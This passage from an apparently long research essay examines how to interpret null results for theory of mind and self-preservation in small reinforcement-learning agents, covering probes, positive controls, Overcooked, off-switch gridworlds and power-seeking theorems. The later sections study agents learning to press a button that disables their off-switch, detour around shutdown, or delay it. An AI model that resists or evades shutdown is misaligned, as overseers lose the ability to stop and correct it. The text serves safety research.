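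Thomas illustrated this reasoning with rats. In an oddity problem, the animal sees two matching stimuli and a different one, and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out. His rats received 300 such problems with five trials each. Early in training they were already better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but they stayed at chance on the first trial throughout. The second-trial success shows that the rats could perceive the stimuli, make the response and wanted the reward. Thomas concluded that they lacked the concept of oddity. They learned anew in each problem which stimulus was rewarded, and an experimenter who averaged over all five trials would have credited them with a concept they gave no sign of having.

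Thomas could not get this result published at first. A reviewer and the editor both mentioned that it was negative. He thought it unfair of Macphail to demand consistent reports of failure when the field's journals were reluctant to print them.

### A ladder for the gridworld agent

The gridworld group can build a similar ladder. The tasks below all use the same board, input format, moves and reward size.

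| Task | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Fetch and deliver parcels alone | The agent can see parcels and steer |
| Deliver without colliding with a moving partner | It takes in where the partner is and reacts |
| See a signal at the start and go to the matching cell 40 steps later | It can remember a fact for long enough |
| Divide the work when the input displays the partner's speed | It can turn knowledge of the speed into a good division |
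| Divide the work when nothing displays the speed | It can also work the speed out from what the partner does |

The fourth task adapts the check from *EnactToM*. An agent that passes it and the memory task but fails the fifth probably has trouble with the inference itself. An agent that fails the fourth either has a more basic problem or is in an environment that rewards a good division too little for the agent to learn one. For self-preservation, the group could first put a reward on the button, to check that the agent can reach it, and then add a cell that always ends the episode, to check that the agent can learn to avoid it.

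A ladder of tasks is harder to interpret for trained networks than for rats, because the same rat can attempt every level. An agent that learns only from reward has to train on each task. If the group trains a separate network for each one, the network that passes the memory task is not the one that failed to adapt to its partner. The comparison is then evidence about GRUs of this size under this kind of training, and weaker evidence about the particular agent with the null result. Training one network on all five tasks together avoids this problem, but the training is longer and harder.

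Higher levels can also add demands that nobody intended. Working out the partner's speed takes several deliveries, so the fifth task may require a longer memory than the third task tested. The group should measure how far back the useful evidence lies and set the delay in the memory task to match.

### Positive controls

Passing the lower tasks shows that an agent was able to take the test, but not that the test would have detected theory of mind. Checking this requires a positive control, an agent known to have theory of mind that takes exactly the same test.

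People can serve as the control for written tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 language models with 613 people on 192 short stories about true and false beliefs. The people answered about 82.7 percent correctly, so someone with an ordinary theory of mind gets roughly one story in six wrong. The best models scored 74.5 percent, which is about 25 points below a perfect score but only about 8 points below the human score.

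For gridworlds, one candidate is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained from scratch to predict other agents' behaviour by observing them (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). One part of the network summarises an agent's character from its past episodes, another summarises its mental state from the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

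Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet a gridworld version of the false-belief test. ToMnet observed agents that could see only the 5-by-5 square around them. Each agent had to reach a starred cell before collecting its favourite object, and sometimes the objects swapped places just as it got there. Agents close enough to see the swap changed course, while those farther away headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet's input showed the whole board, including every swap, but it still predicted that agents who had missed a swap would act on their outdated information. It did this for agents it had not been trained on, and even when its training had included no swaps. However, it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps affected agents.

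ToMnet is only a partial control for the parcel test. It is given a view of the whole board and trained directly to predict, whereas the GRU agent is rewarded for parcels and has to learn from that reward that its partner's speed matters. ToMnet can show that a probe or a measure of prediction works, but it never acts, so it can't be used to check a measure based on parcel deliveries. A probe that works on ToMnet may also be less sensitive on the GRU, because ToMnet is trained only to predict.

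To check the behavioural measure, the group can write a short program by hand as a positive control. It could time the partner's first few deliveries, estimate the partner's speed at each job and divide the work accordingly. A second version, with its estimate fixed at the average, would be a negative control, and its pass rate would estimate the false-positive rate. To check the probe, the group could train a few GRUs with an extra reward for predicting the partner's speed. It could also use the Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, since they are GRUs too.

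A handful of controls is not enough to establish high sensitivity. If the test detects the property in all of n independent controls, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.55 for five controls and 0.86 for twenty. The capable agent considered earlier has the property with probability 0.8 if the claim is true, and its test has a false-positive rate of 0.02. A null result for that agent gives a likelihood ratio against the claim of 1.8 if the sensitivity is 0.55 and 3.2 if it is 0.86.

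The controls should also vary in strength. A program that follows its estimate at every step is the easiest to detect, and a test that always detects it may miss an agent that adapts to its partner only a little. The group can weaken the control by having it follow the estimate on only half or a fifth of its decisions, for example, and then report the weakest version that the test still detects. A null result then means that the agent adapts less than that version does, if it adapts at all.

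A control can also pass for an unexpected reason. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that language models solve false-belief stories largely by tracking any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, even when no one's mind is involved. They leave open whether belief-specific computation also contributes. Validating a test on such models would show that it can detect mismatch tracking, but not whether it can detect theory of mind in a stricter sense. A handwritten control has the advantage that anyone can see how it works.

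### How probes mislead

The group should measure behaviour and internal information separately, because either can be present without the other. Its probe did not detect the partner's speed in the GRU's hidden state, and that null result needs as much scrutiny as the behavioural one.

The standard probe is linear. It compares a weighted sum of the network's activations with a threshold, so it can only find information that a weighted sum can pick out. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state, a and b, are each either 1 or −1, and they are equal when the partner is fast and differ when it is slow. If every combination is equally common, a and b both average zero for fast and for slow partners, and no weighted sum separates fast from slow, although the product ab does, because it is 1 for fast partners and −1 for slow ones. A GRU's gates multiply numbers together, so a GRU could use this code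 even though a linear probe would not detect it.

A more flexible probe can read the product, but it may also learn to compute the answer instead of finding it in the network. The usual safeguard is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and measure its accuracy when there is nothing to find.

An experiment can also miss a property by testing the wrong activations or testing at the wrong time. In the models that Steele and colleagues studied, one set of activations holds the colour of the cup, while a different set, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers from Anna's belief or from reality. Experimenters who altered only the first set would see both kinds of answer change together, and might conclude that the model does not distinguish belief from reality. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports an example where timing mattered, in two small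 recurrent agents heading for separate goals in a 9-by-7 gridworld. A linear probe was used on one agent to predict which of three corridors its partner would take. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.344 at the start of the episode, no better than guessing, and 0.903 by the fifth step, so probing only the first step would have given a null result.

That same experiment shows the opposite error, because the probe found information that the agent may not have been using, at least not in that form. Injecting the direction found by the probe back into the running agent, to make it act as if its partner were going elsewhere, did not change its longer-term behaviour. Millière and Buckner compare reading out such information to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Somebody with good enough instruments could do it, but the pond does not represent the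 word. The two agents also shared one set of weights, so some of what the probe read may have reflected the agent's own tendencies. By the fifth step, the partner's position may also have largely revealed its corridor. Training a second probe on the agent's raw input would show how much the hidden state adds.

Many researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by deleting the direction that the probe found and checking whether performance falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Jiang trained small transformers, state-space models, LSTMs and GRUs, with four layers of 128 numbers each, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, track a series of rearrangements of three objects, and count how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, its accuracy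 was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The deletion had not removed the information because the network had stored it in more than one direction.

Jiang instead trains a probe, deletes what it finds, and repeats until a linear probe can no longer beat chance or the number of deletions reaches a set limit. Jiang then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The full procedure removed between 78 and 98 percent of the networks' accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions removed at most 4 percent. On the first two tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9 percent, which made it look as if the networks did not need the information.

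Deletion tests need particular care with recurrent networks. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from a GRU layer, most of the layer, caused a 64 percent drop, so a large drop after deleting that many directions is weak evidence that those particular directions matter. Deleting 32 directions was more informative, causing a 73 percent drop for directions the probes had found and a 14 percent drop for random ones.

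The procedure removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. In one run of a state-space model on the odd-or-even task, a newly trained probe scored 0.514 after the procedure, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the task as well as before. A linear probe would have returned a null result on that altered network even though the network still had the information it needed for the task.

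Probes can also saturate. On the bracket task, probes scored perfectly at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture, so the choice of best layer depended on how Jiang broke the tie. In one small state-space model, deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by 12 to 14 percent at one of the tied layers and had no effect at the other. Saturation can also hide differences between agents. If the partner is only ever fast or slow, a probe may read its speed perfectly from both a GRU and a transformer even though one of them keeps a much finer estimate. Using ten speeds instead of two could reveal the difference.

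If the gridworld group's controls pass, the agent completes the easier tasks, and neither a linear nor a more flexible probe recovers the partner's speed at any point in the episode, the group can say with some confidence that its agent did not learn to model its partner. If one of the new probes does recover the speed but the agent still divides the work the same way, the original null result was partly due to a flaw in the test. The group should then check whether using the speed would have increased the agent's reward.

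## Checking that the environment gave the agent a reason to model others

An agent that learns only from reward has a reason to track its partner's speed only if doing so earns more reward. This requires four conditions. Partners must differ in a trait that the agent can't see directly, and that trait must change which action is best for the agent. The agent's observations must reveal the trait early enough for the agent to use it. Finally, there must be no simpler cue that would lead the agent to the same actions. If any of these conditions fails, a capable agent of any architecture may ignore its partner, which would be consistent with the architecture-general claim.

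### What knowing the partner is worth

Suppose every parcel in the gridworld needs one fetch and one delivery. In an episode, half the partners can manage 6 fetches or 2 deliveries, and the other half can manage 2 fetches or 6 deliveries. The agent can manage 4 of either. It picks one plan for the whole episode, and the partner takes whatever job is left.

| The agent's plan | Parcels with a strong fetcher | Parcels with a strong deliverer | Average |
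|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fetch | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Do both jobs alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that knows its partner always completes 4 parcels, while one that doesn't can average no more than 3. The value of knowing is the difference,

V = E[max_a R(a, θ)] − max_a E[R(a, θ)],

where θ is the partner's type, a is the agent's plan and R is the number of parcels. Here V is 1.

If the agent were faster and could manage 14 fetches or 14 deliveries, it would complete 7 parcels working alone. If it shared the work, it and its partner would complete at most 6, because the partner couldn't keep up. Working alone would be the best plan whoever the partner was, so V would be 0, even though the partners would differ as much as before.

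V can also be 0 when the partner strongly affects the score. If half the partners are fast at both jobs (6 and 6) and half are slow at both (2 and 2), the original agent completes 4 parcels with a fast partner and 2 with a slow one. With either partner, it completes the same number whether it fetches or delivers, so knowing the partner's speed would not help.

V is calculated for an agent that knows the type from the start, but a real agent has to infer it. If its guess is right with probability p, it averages 4p + 2(1 − p) parcels, which beats the best fixed plan by 2p − 1. An agent that guesses right three times in four therefore gains half a parcel on average. The gain is smaller still if the agent needs the first quarter of the episode to form its guess.

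An agent can get most of the remaining benefit by following a simple cue. For example, going where parcels pile up might bring in an average of 3.9. Modelling the partner would then add only 0.1, which is the figure that matters for interpreting a null result. Tests of language models have a similar weakness. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found theory-of-mind tasks on which a model could reach up to 99 percent accuracy by exploiting spurious patterns.

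### The Overcooked experiment

Mon-Williams and colleagues designed their version of Overcooked so that an agent would earn more reward by modelling its partner. The agent and its partner share a small kitchen, in one of five layouts, and earn reward for every soup they deliver. There are two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner has a waiting time for each job, which sets how long it pauses between actions. The waiting times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests, so most test partners had at least one waiting time that was new to the agent. The agent never sees the waiting times, but it has an extra action that sets which job the partner works on.

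Like the agent in the running example, this one was a GRU with a 128-dimensional hidden state, trained with PPO. Unlike the ToMnet of Rabinowitz and colleagues, it had no component for modelling partners and received no reward for predicting them. Its only extra help was some reward for intermediate cooking steps early in training.

The experimenters compared this agent with three others: a memoryless network, a GRU trained with a single partner, and a GRU that met the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. This last agent's partners changed jobs halfway through so that it could still observe both speeds.

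The GRU with varied partners and control over them delivered more soup than the memoryless network or the single-partner GRU. It also did more to match partners to the job they were faster at.

The experimenters then used linear probes to test what the three GRUs had stored about their partners' speeds. They recorded hidden states with 46 partners in each layout, over 20 episodes per partner. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy rose during the episode for all three GRUs, and was highest for the agent with varied partners and control and lowest for the agent without control. The agent without control had trained with the full range of partners, but its hidden state held less information about their speeds than that of the GRU trained with only one partner.

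This is the finding that matters most for null results, because most experimenters would think to add variety among partners first, and here it was not enough. A plausible explanation is that any recurrent network's hidden state retains traces of recent input, including how often the partner moves, and that an agent with no use for this information learns to discard it.

An appendix describes an even easier way to lose the effect. The agent paused for 2 steps between actions. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties, much like the fast agent in the parcel example, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good policy. They give no figures for either case, but a group that chose the faster setting could have reported a null result for an architecture that does model partners at a slightly lower speed.

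Two further experiments tested how flexible the modelling was and how much the agent needed to see. In the first, the experimenters paired the agent for 300 steps with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, then swapped in a partner with the opposite profile. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three layouts tested. The agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and its hidden states came to resemble those from episodes with that type of partner throughout. About half of the training episodes had included such swaps, at unpredictable times, so the agent had learned to keep checking its partner.

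In the second, the agent was nearly blind. It received only its own position, its orientation and whatever it was holding, so it could not see its partner. Partners now differed in how often they acted at random instead of preparing ingredients. The blind GRU trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average, against 5.8 for a blind GRU trained with one partner and 1.08 for a memoryless network. An agent can evidently learn something about a partner from the effects of the partner's work alone, so a narrow field of view does not by itself explain a null result. However, the test was coarse, because test partners acted at random either at most 10 percent of the time or at least 90 percent. The agent mainly needed to know whether its partner was preparing ingredients.

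### What the Overcooked experiment leaves open

Estimating a partner's speed tells an agent what the partner can do, but an agent could estimate the speed of a conveyor belt in the same way. Nobody in these kitchens held a false belief. The result therefore fits the broad definition of theory of mind used here but gives little reason to expect that a similar agent would pass a false-belief test. It also comes from a single game in which, unusually, the agent could give its partner orders.

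The probes recovered some information in every condition. If Mon-Williams and colleagues had trained only the agent without control, above-baseline probe accuracy might have looked like partner modelling, so their case depends on the comparison between conditions. They did not show that the stored information guides the agent's choices. They suggest testing this in future by starting an agent with the hidden state it had at the end of an earlier episode with the same partner and seeing whether it adapts faster.

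The single-partner GRU may also have done badly because it met unfamiliar positions in the kitchen, which would have little to do with understanding partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in the standard game, each playing only with itself, and then paired them with one another. In the Counter Circuit layout, the average score fell from 163 to 59. When they repeated the training, still without mixing agents, but started episodes from situations that had come up in games between different agents, mixed pairs averaged 140. Much of the original failure had therefore come from unfamiliar positions. Mon-Williams and colleagues randomised the starting state of every episode, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

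The objection also applies to null results. An agent whose performance collapses with a new partner may model partners well but be unable to handle an unfamiliar situation, such as an onion on the wrong counter.

### Partners that an agent can learn by heart

Agents that train together often settle on a convention, a fixed pattern that each can rely on without watching the others. This removes the variation in behaviour that would make modelling the others worthwhile, and it can happen even when the reward seems to require modelling.

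Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, designed a game in which the reward is the accuracy of predictions about others. Each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other agents will choose, after seeing only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. GRU agents that trained together scored 9.97 and memoryless agents 9.59, but agents that received no observations also scored about 9. All of them had settled on simple habits that were easy to predict without observations.

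When the experimenters replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones, the scores of every type of agent fell to between 4 and 5. They then trained new agents alongside scripted partners from the start. These partners cycled through their actions at a fixed pace but began each episode at a random point in the cycle, so the agents could not rely on a convention. GRU agents learned to work out the cycle and predict it, while memoryless agents did worse and blind agents failed. The GRUs had 128 numbers in their hidden state in both versions, so a null result from the first version would have been due to the game rather than the size of the network. The second version also shows that an agent can learn to model a partner it has no power over, as long as the partner's behaviour changes what the agent should do.

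Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) were studying intentions in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* when they happened upon conventions. They trained three memoryless agents to spread out over three landmarks. With ordinary training, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one typical run, the third agent ended at the third landmark in 99 percent of successful episodes. They then put this agent with two scripted agents that each occupied a fixed landmark. The team succeeded in 78 percent of episodes when the third landmark was free, but in only 5 and 2 percent when the free landmark was one of the other two.

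Shuffling the order in which agents appeared in one another's input prevented them from relying on fixed roles, and agents trained this way did about as well with the scripted partners as with each other. A linear probe on their first hidden layer could also predict another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70 percent accuracy, better than the same kind of probe on the raw input. Comparing this with the chance level of 33 percent overstates the result, because an agent's own destination is enough to rule out one landmark for each of the others, and a guess between the remaining two would be right about half the time whenever the team spreads out successfully.

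Competition can reward modelling too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs, again with 128 numbers in the hidden state, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs that cooperated with randomly drawn probabilities after each possible outcome, and nothing in its input identified the opponent.

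The agents learned to recognise a program's strategy during the game and respond to it. They also came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the same ability, because an agent that adapts to its opponent can be pressured by it, and two such agents push each other towards cooperation. The agents ended up defecting against each other when the experimenters removed the programs, and also when they kept the programs but told each agent at the start whom it faced. In the second case, information about the opponent was just as useful, but the agents no longer had to infer it.

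Mutual defection is only indirect evidence that the inference was missing, but the second comparison is a warning for anyone building a gridworld. If a colour, starting position or identification number reveals the partner's type, the agent doesn't need theory of mind to work it out.

### Popular benchmarks often ask for less than they seem to

A group may prefer to use an established environment. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative benchmarks. They trained recurrent and memoryless agents with the same ten seeds and tested whether memory raised the score. Memory reliably helped in only 16 scenarios, and in none of the five original Overcooked layouts. Yet the agents' actions depended detectably on past events in all 37. Agents often carry information about the past that doesn't raise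 their score, which is one more reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that the environment rewarded that information.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also used Overcooked, but they found partner modelling in a version where partners varied, their speeds were hidden, and the agent had some control over its partner's job. In the standard game, both cooks learn together and can see the whole kitchen. We can therefore infer very little from a benchmark's name about whether the environment gave an agent a reason to model others.

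Gessler and colleagues built a second version of Overcooked that restricts what each cook can see and hides the recipe from some of them. In the audit, one agent's private information helped to predict another's actions in 9 of the 11 new layouts, compared with 1 of the 5 old ones. Memory still made no reliable difference in any of the 11. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) describes an environment aimed more directly at mental states, in which all agents can speak, listen, watch one another and move freely. Even when an environment is designed for this purpose, researchers still need to check whether its rewards require agents to model one another.

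If a recurrent agent does no better than a memoryless one in the audit, either memory is no help in that environment or the agent has not learned to use it. Tessera and colleagues found no significant gain from memory in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Hanabi is a popular test of theory of mind because players have to work out why a teammate gave a particular clue. Tessera and colleagues attributed the result to algorithms that failed to make good use of memory. A group therefore cannot take its own agent's failure as proof that the environment was poor, because that failure is what it is trying to explain.

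### A strong incentive is not always enough

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a gridworld version of the chimpanzees' competition for food. The agent, which had an LSTM with 128 cells, earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant animal's view and lost 1,000 for eating food within it. These rewards gave the agent a very clear incentive to take the dominant animal's perspective.

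The experimenters varied only how the agent saw and moved. Its view was either egocentric, centred on the agent and turning with it, or map-like, with north always at the top. Its moves were either relative (forward, left) or absolute (north, west). The agent learned the task well only with the egocentric view and relative moves, taking safe food in 93 percent of cases and avoiding dangerous food in 99 percent. With the worst of the other three combinations, it took safe food in only 33 percent of cases.

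The difficulty lay in turning a judgement about what the rival could see into steps across the board, rather than in making the judgement. When Labash and colleagues trained a similar network only to judge what the rival could see, without moving, it learned more easily from the map-like view, passing 90 percent accuracy after four rounds of training. With the egocentric view, it reached about 83 percent after twenty. A linear probe could also reliably read from three of the four types of agent whether the rival saw the food, and at least two of those three performed poorly.

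The successful agent's result also calls for caution. The board had no obstacles, so a rule based on which way the rival faced and where the food was would solve the task. The agent trained on this one task for 20 million steps, whereas chimpanzees and children pass such tests without special training. Labash and colleagues therefore call the achievement "level 0" perspective taking.

### A checklist for the environment

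The gridworld group can check most of these conditions before training another agent. The difference in parcels between its two handwritten controls, the adapting program and the one with a fixed estimate, shows roughly how much modelling helps.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the partner's hidden trait vary from episode to episode? | Draw it at random each time, and include scripted partners that cannot settle into a convention with the agent |
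| Does the trait change the agent's best action? | Compare the adapting program with the best program that treats all partners alike |
| Can the agent find out in time? | Train a separate network to predict the trait from what the agent has observed up to each step |
| Does a simpler cue do the job? | Write a program that follows the cue, train a memoryless agent, and see how close they come to the adapting program |
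| Is the gain large enough to learn from? | Compare it with the ordinary variation in reward between episodes |
| Can the agent act on the knowledge? | Display the partner's speed in the input, and try another format for the view and the moves |

The fixed program has to be the best of its kind, or the comparison will exaggerate the value of modelling. A poorly written adapting program will understate it, so a gap of zero is a reason to try writing a better one.

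The size of the gain matters because small gains are hard to detect in noisy scores. If scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1.5 parcels, an experimenter needs about 35 episodes with each program to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 1 parcel at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.1 parcels with the same probability takes about 3,500 episodes with each program. Although a learning algorithm doesn't run significance tests, it has to find the same difference in the same noise while its policy keeps changing.

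If the adapting program scores no higher than the cue-following one, the group's null result provides almost no evidence about GRUs. The group could then slow the agent down, choose partners with more lopsided skills or hide the waiting parcels from view, and train again. It could also test its agent in the Overcooked kitchens or in the prediction game with scripted partners. Small GRUs have already learned to track their partners in both, so a lack of incentive would be a poor explanation if the group's agent failed.

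## Checking that the environment gave the agent a reason to preserve itself

The gridworld group's other null result was that its agent walked past the button that disables the off-switch. An agent that learns only from reward will learn to press such a button only if shutdown can happen during training, because otherwise it never finds out what shutdown does. Something in the agent's input or memory must also signal when shutdown is near, and the agent must be able to take some action that prevents it. Finally, shutdown must reduce the agent's reward by more than that action does.

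### What the button is worth

Let p be the probability of shutdown if the agent leaves the button alone and q the probability if it presses. Let L be the reward that a shutdown would cost and C the reward that the agent gives up in order to press. Pressing pays when

(p − q) × L > C.

The off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues meets this condition easily. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. Pressing the button reduces the agent's return by 4 and lowers the chance of freezing from 50 percent to zero. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so it loses at least 42, and the left-hand side is at least half of that, or 21.

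The agent has less to lose from shutdown in the group's own gridworld, because it shares its reward with a partner and keeps earning while frozen. A partner that can manage 6 fetches or 2 deliveries in an episode completes 1.5 parcels on its own. With an agent that doesn't model its partner, the pair averages 3 parcels. Freezing at the very start loses the agent 1.5 parcels rather than all 3, and freezing later loses it less. If the agent can also go around the off-switch cell with little loss of reward, it may gain nothing by pressing the button. An agent that takes this detour has avoided shutdown, but a test that counts only button presses would record a null result.

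People who use the off-switch gridworld as a safety test want the agent to walk past the button. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the safe behaviour as remaining indifferent to interruptions. Safety papers may therefore report a null result for self-preservation as a pass.

### Survival as a means and as an end

Some environments reward survival directly, with a point for every step the agent stays alive or a penalty for dying. An agent trained in one of them will probably avoid shutdown, but only because its designers rewarded it for surviving. The instrumental convergence argument is about survival as a means to some other reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

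Rewards can also make shutdown attractive. Designers of gridworlds often subtract a point per step to encourage speed. If shutdown ends the episode, an agent that is 60 steps from a goal worth 50 points loses a net 10 points by continuing to the goal and none by walking into the off-switch.

An agent can pursue survival even if nobody rewards it directly for surviving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent whose designers want it to shut down. Because steps towards shutdown are useful, the agent may come to treat them as rewarding in themselves, which gives it an incentive to stay on and keep taking them.

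The group can test whether its agent values survival for its own sake or only as a means to reward by using boards where staying on brings no further reward. An agent that values survival only as a means has no reason to press the button once it has delivered the last parcel. If it still presses, it may value survival for its own sake, or it may have formed a habit on training boards where pressing always helped it earn reward. Training the agent on both kinds of board makes such a habit less likely.

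### How many goals favour survival

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical support for survival as a means to other goals. It models the world as a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. The agent sees the whole state and behaves optimally. For the result about shutdown, it also maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters.

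The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a Pac-Man who can die, get a cherry or get an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four make a fruit the best. Swapping death's value with the cherry's turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's produces another.

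In the simple symmetric case, the agent can choose between shutdown and n alternatives that are as easy to reach and to stay in. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is best under an equal share of the possible reward functions (leaving out ties), so avoiding shutdown is optimal for

n/(n + 1)

of them. That is two thirds for Pac-Man's two fruits and 90 percent for nine alternatives.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to agents that don't behave optimally, as long as changing the goal can redirect their choices from death to other outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that picks the same outcome whatever its goal, and a badly trained agent stuck on one route may be much like that.

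Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, derive the same fraction for a trained agent that meets a shutdown option in a new situation. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal consistent with its behaviour in training is equally likely, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can revisit some other states. Each of these states counts towards n if the agent's expected number of visits to it, discounted by γ per step, is more than 1.

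If the agent reaches such a state at step t and can stay there, that number is γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.9, states up to 22 steps away count, but at 0.5, only states one step away do.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time can steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. Adding more options would barely change the chance that a decent person walks away, because they would apply what they have learned from experience with other people's property. Thorstad argues that modern trained systems also apply what they have learned to new situations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good rewards.

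The theorem has a more basic limitation for interpreting a null result. It counts reward functions, but a gridworld has only one, and its designers know it, so they can calculate directly whether pressing the button increases the agent's reward. The theorem also describes what would be optimal for an agent of any design, so it fits the architecture-general claim. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular GRU will find the optimal behaviour.

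### The discount can decide the result

The reward in L may arrive long after the agent has given up C, so the comparison depends on the discount. Suppose going to the button makes the agent miss one coin at step 2, and pressing it keeps the agent running long enough to collect one coin at each of steps 6 to 10.

| Discount γ | Value of the missed coin, γ² | Value of the later coins, γ⁶ + … + γ¹⁰ | Better choice |
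|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.18 | Press |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | Walk past |

The same network, trained equally well on the same board, gives a positive result at a discount factor of 0.9 and a null result at 0.5. The best choice changes at about 0.755.

The off-switch gridworld has a similar threshold. Pressing the button doubles the agent's chance of reaching the goal but delays its arrival by four steps. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, this is worthwhile if γ⁴ is more than one half, or γ above about 0.84. Many experimenters use a discount factor of 0.99, which is high enough here but not in every environment. At 0.99, a coin that arrives 500 steps after the agent presses the button is worth less than a hundredth of a coin now. A group that reports a null result should therefore give both its discount factor and the delay between the button press and the reward it protects.

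### Some algorithms learn to ignore interruptions

The learning algorithm can also produce a null when pressing the button would pay. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, compared two classic algorithms that keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. Suppose that the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards

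r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next, whether or not the agent takes the best one. Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, a human interrupts the agent by overriding its actions for a while. They proved that Q-learning still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, because it always estimates an action's value as if the best action will follow. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it can learn to avoid places where interruptions happen.

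In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, by staying where nobody interrupts it. It can earn 1 per step, worth 2 in total, by also visiting a state where a human may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the human does so at least half the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the first. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that interruptions don't bias what Sarsa learns if it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen rather than the forced one.

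The results of Leike and colleagues fit this division, since A2C, which pressed the button, learns in the same way as Sarsa, and Rainbow, which didn't, is based on Q-learning. The proofs don't cover either agent, because they apply only to agents that store values in a table and explore a finite world endlessly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made to ignore interruptions.

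How an experimenter implements shutdown also affects whether the agent has a reason to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has an incentive to stay indoors, and a Q-learning agent would learn to respond to that incentive too. Q-learning is indifferent to interruption only if the human intervenes by overriding the robot's actions.

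The gridworld group used PPO, which, like A2C, learns from the agent's current behaviour, so the algorithm doesn't obviously explain the null result. If the group had used Q-learning and implemented freezing as a forced action, a transformer might well have walked past the button too.

### Small agents that delay their own shutdown

Small non-transformers can learn to delay shutdown when this earns them more reward. Elliott Thornley and colleagues first studied this with a simple table-based learner in a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and many gridworlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each gridworld is at most 5 by 5 cells and contains coins of different values. Shutdown comes after a fixed number of steps, but each gridworld has a button that delays it. The agent's input shows the coins, the button and the number of steps left,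 so shutdown is easy to foresee.

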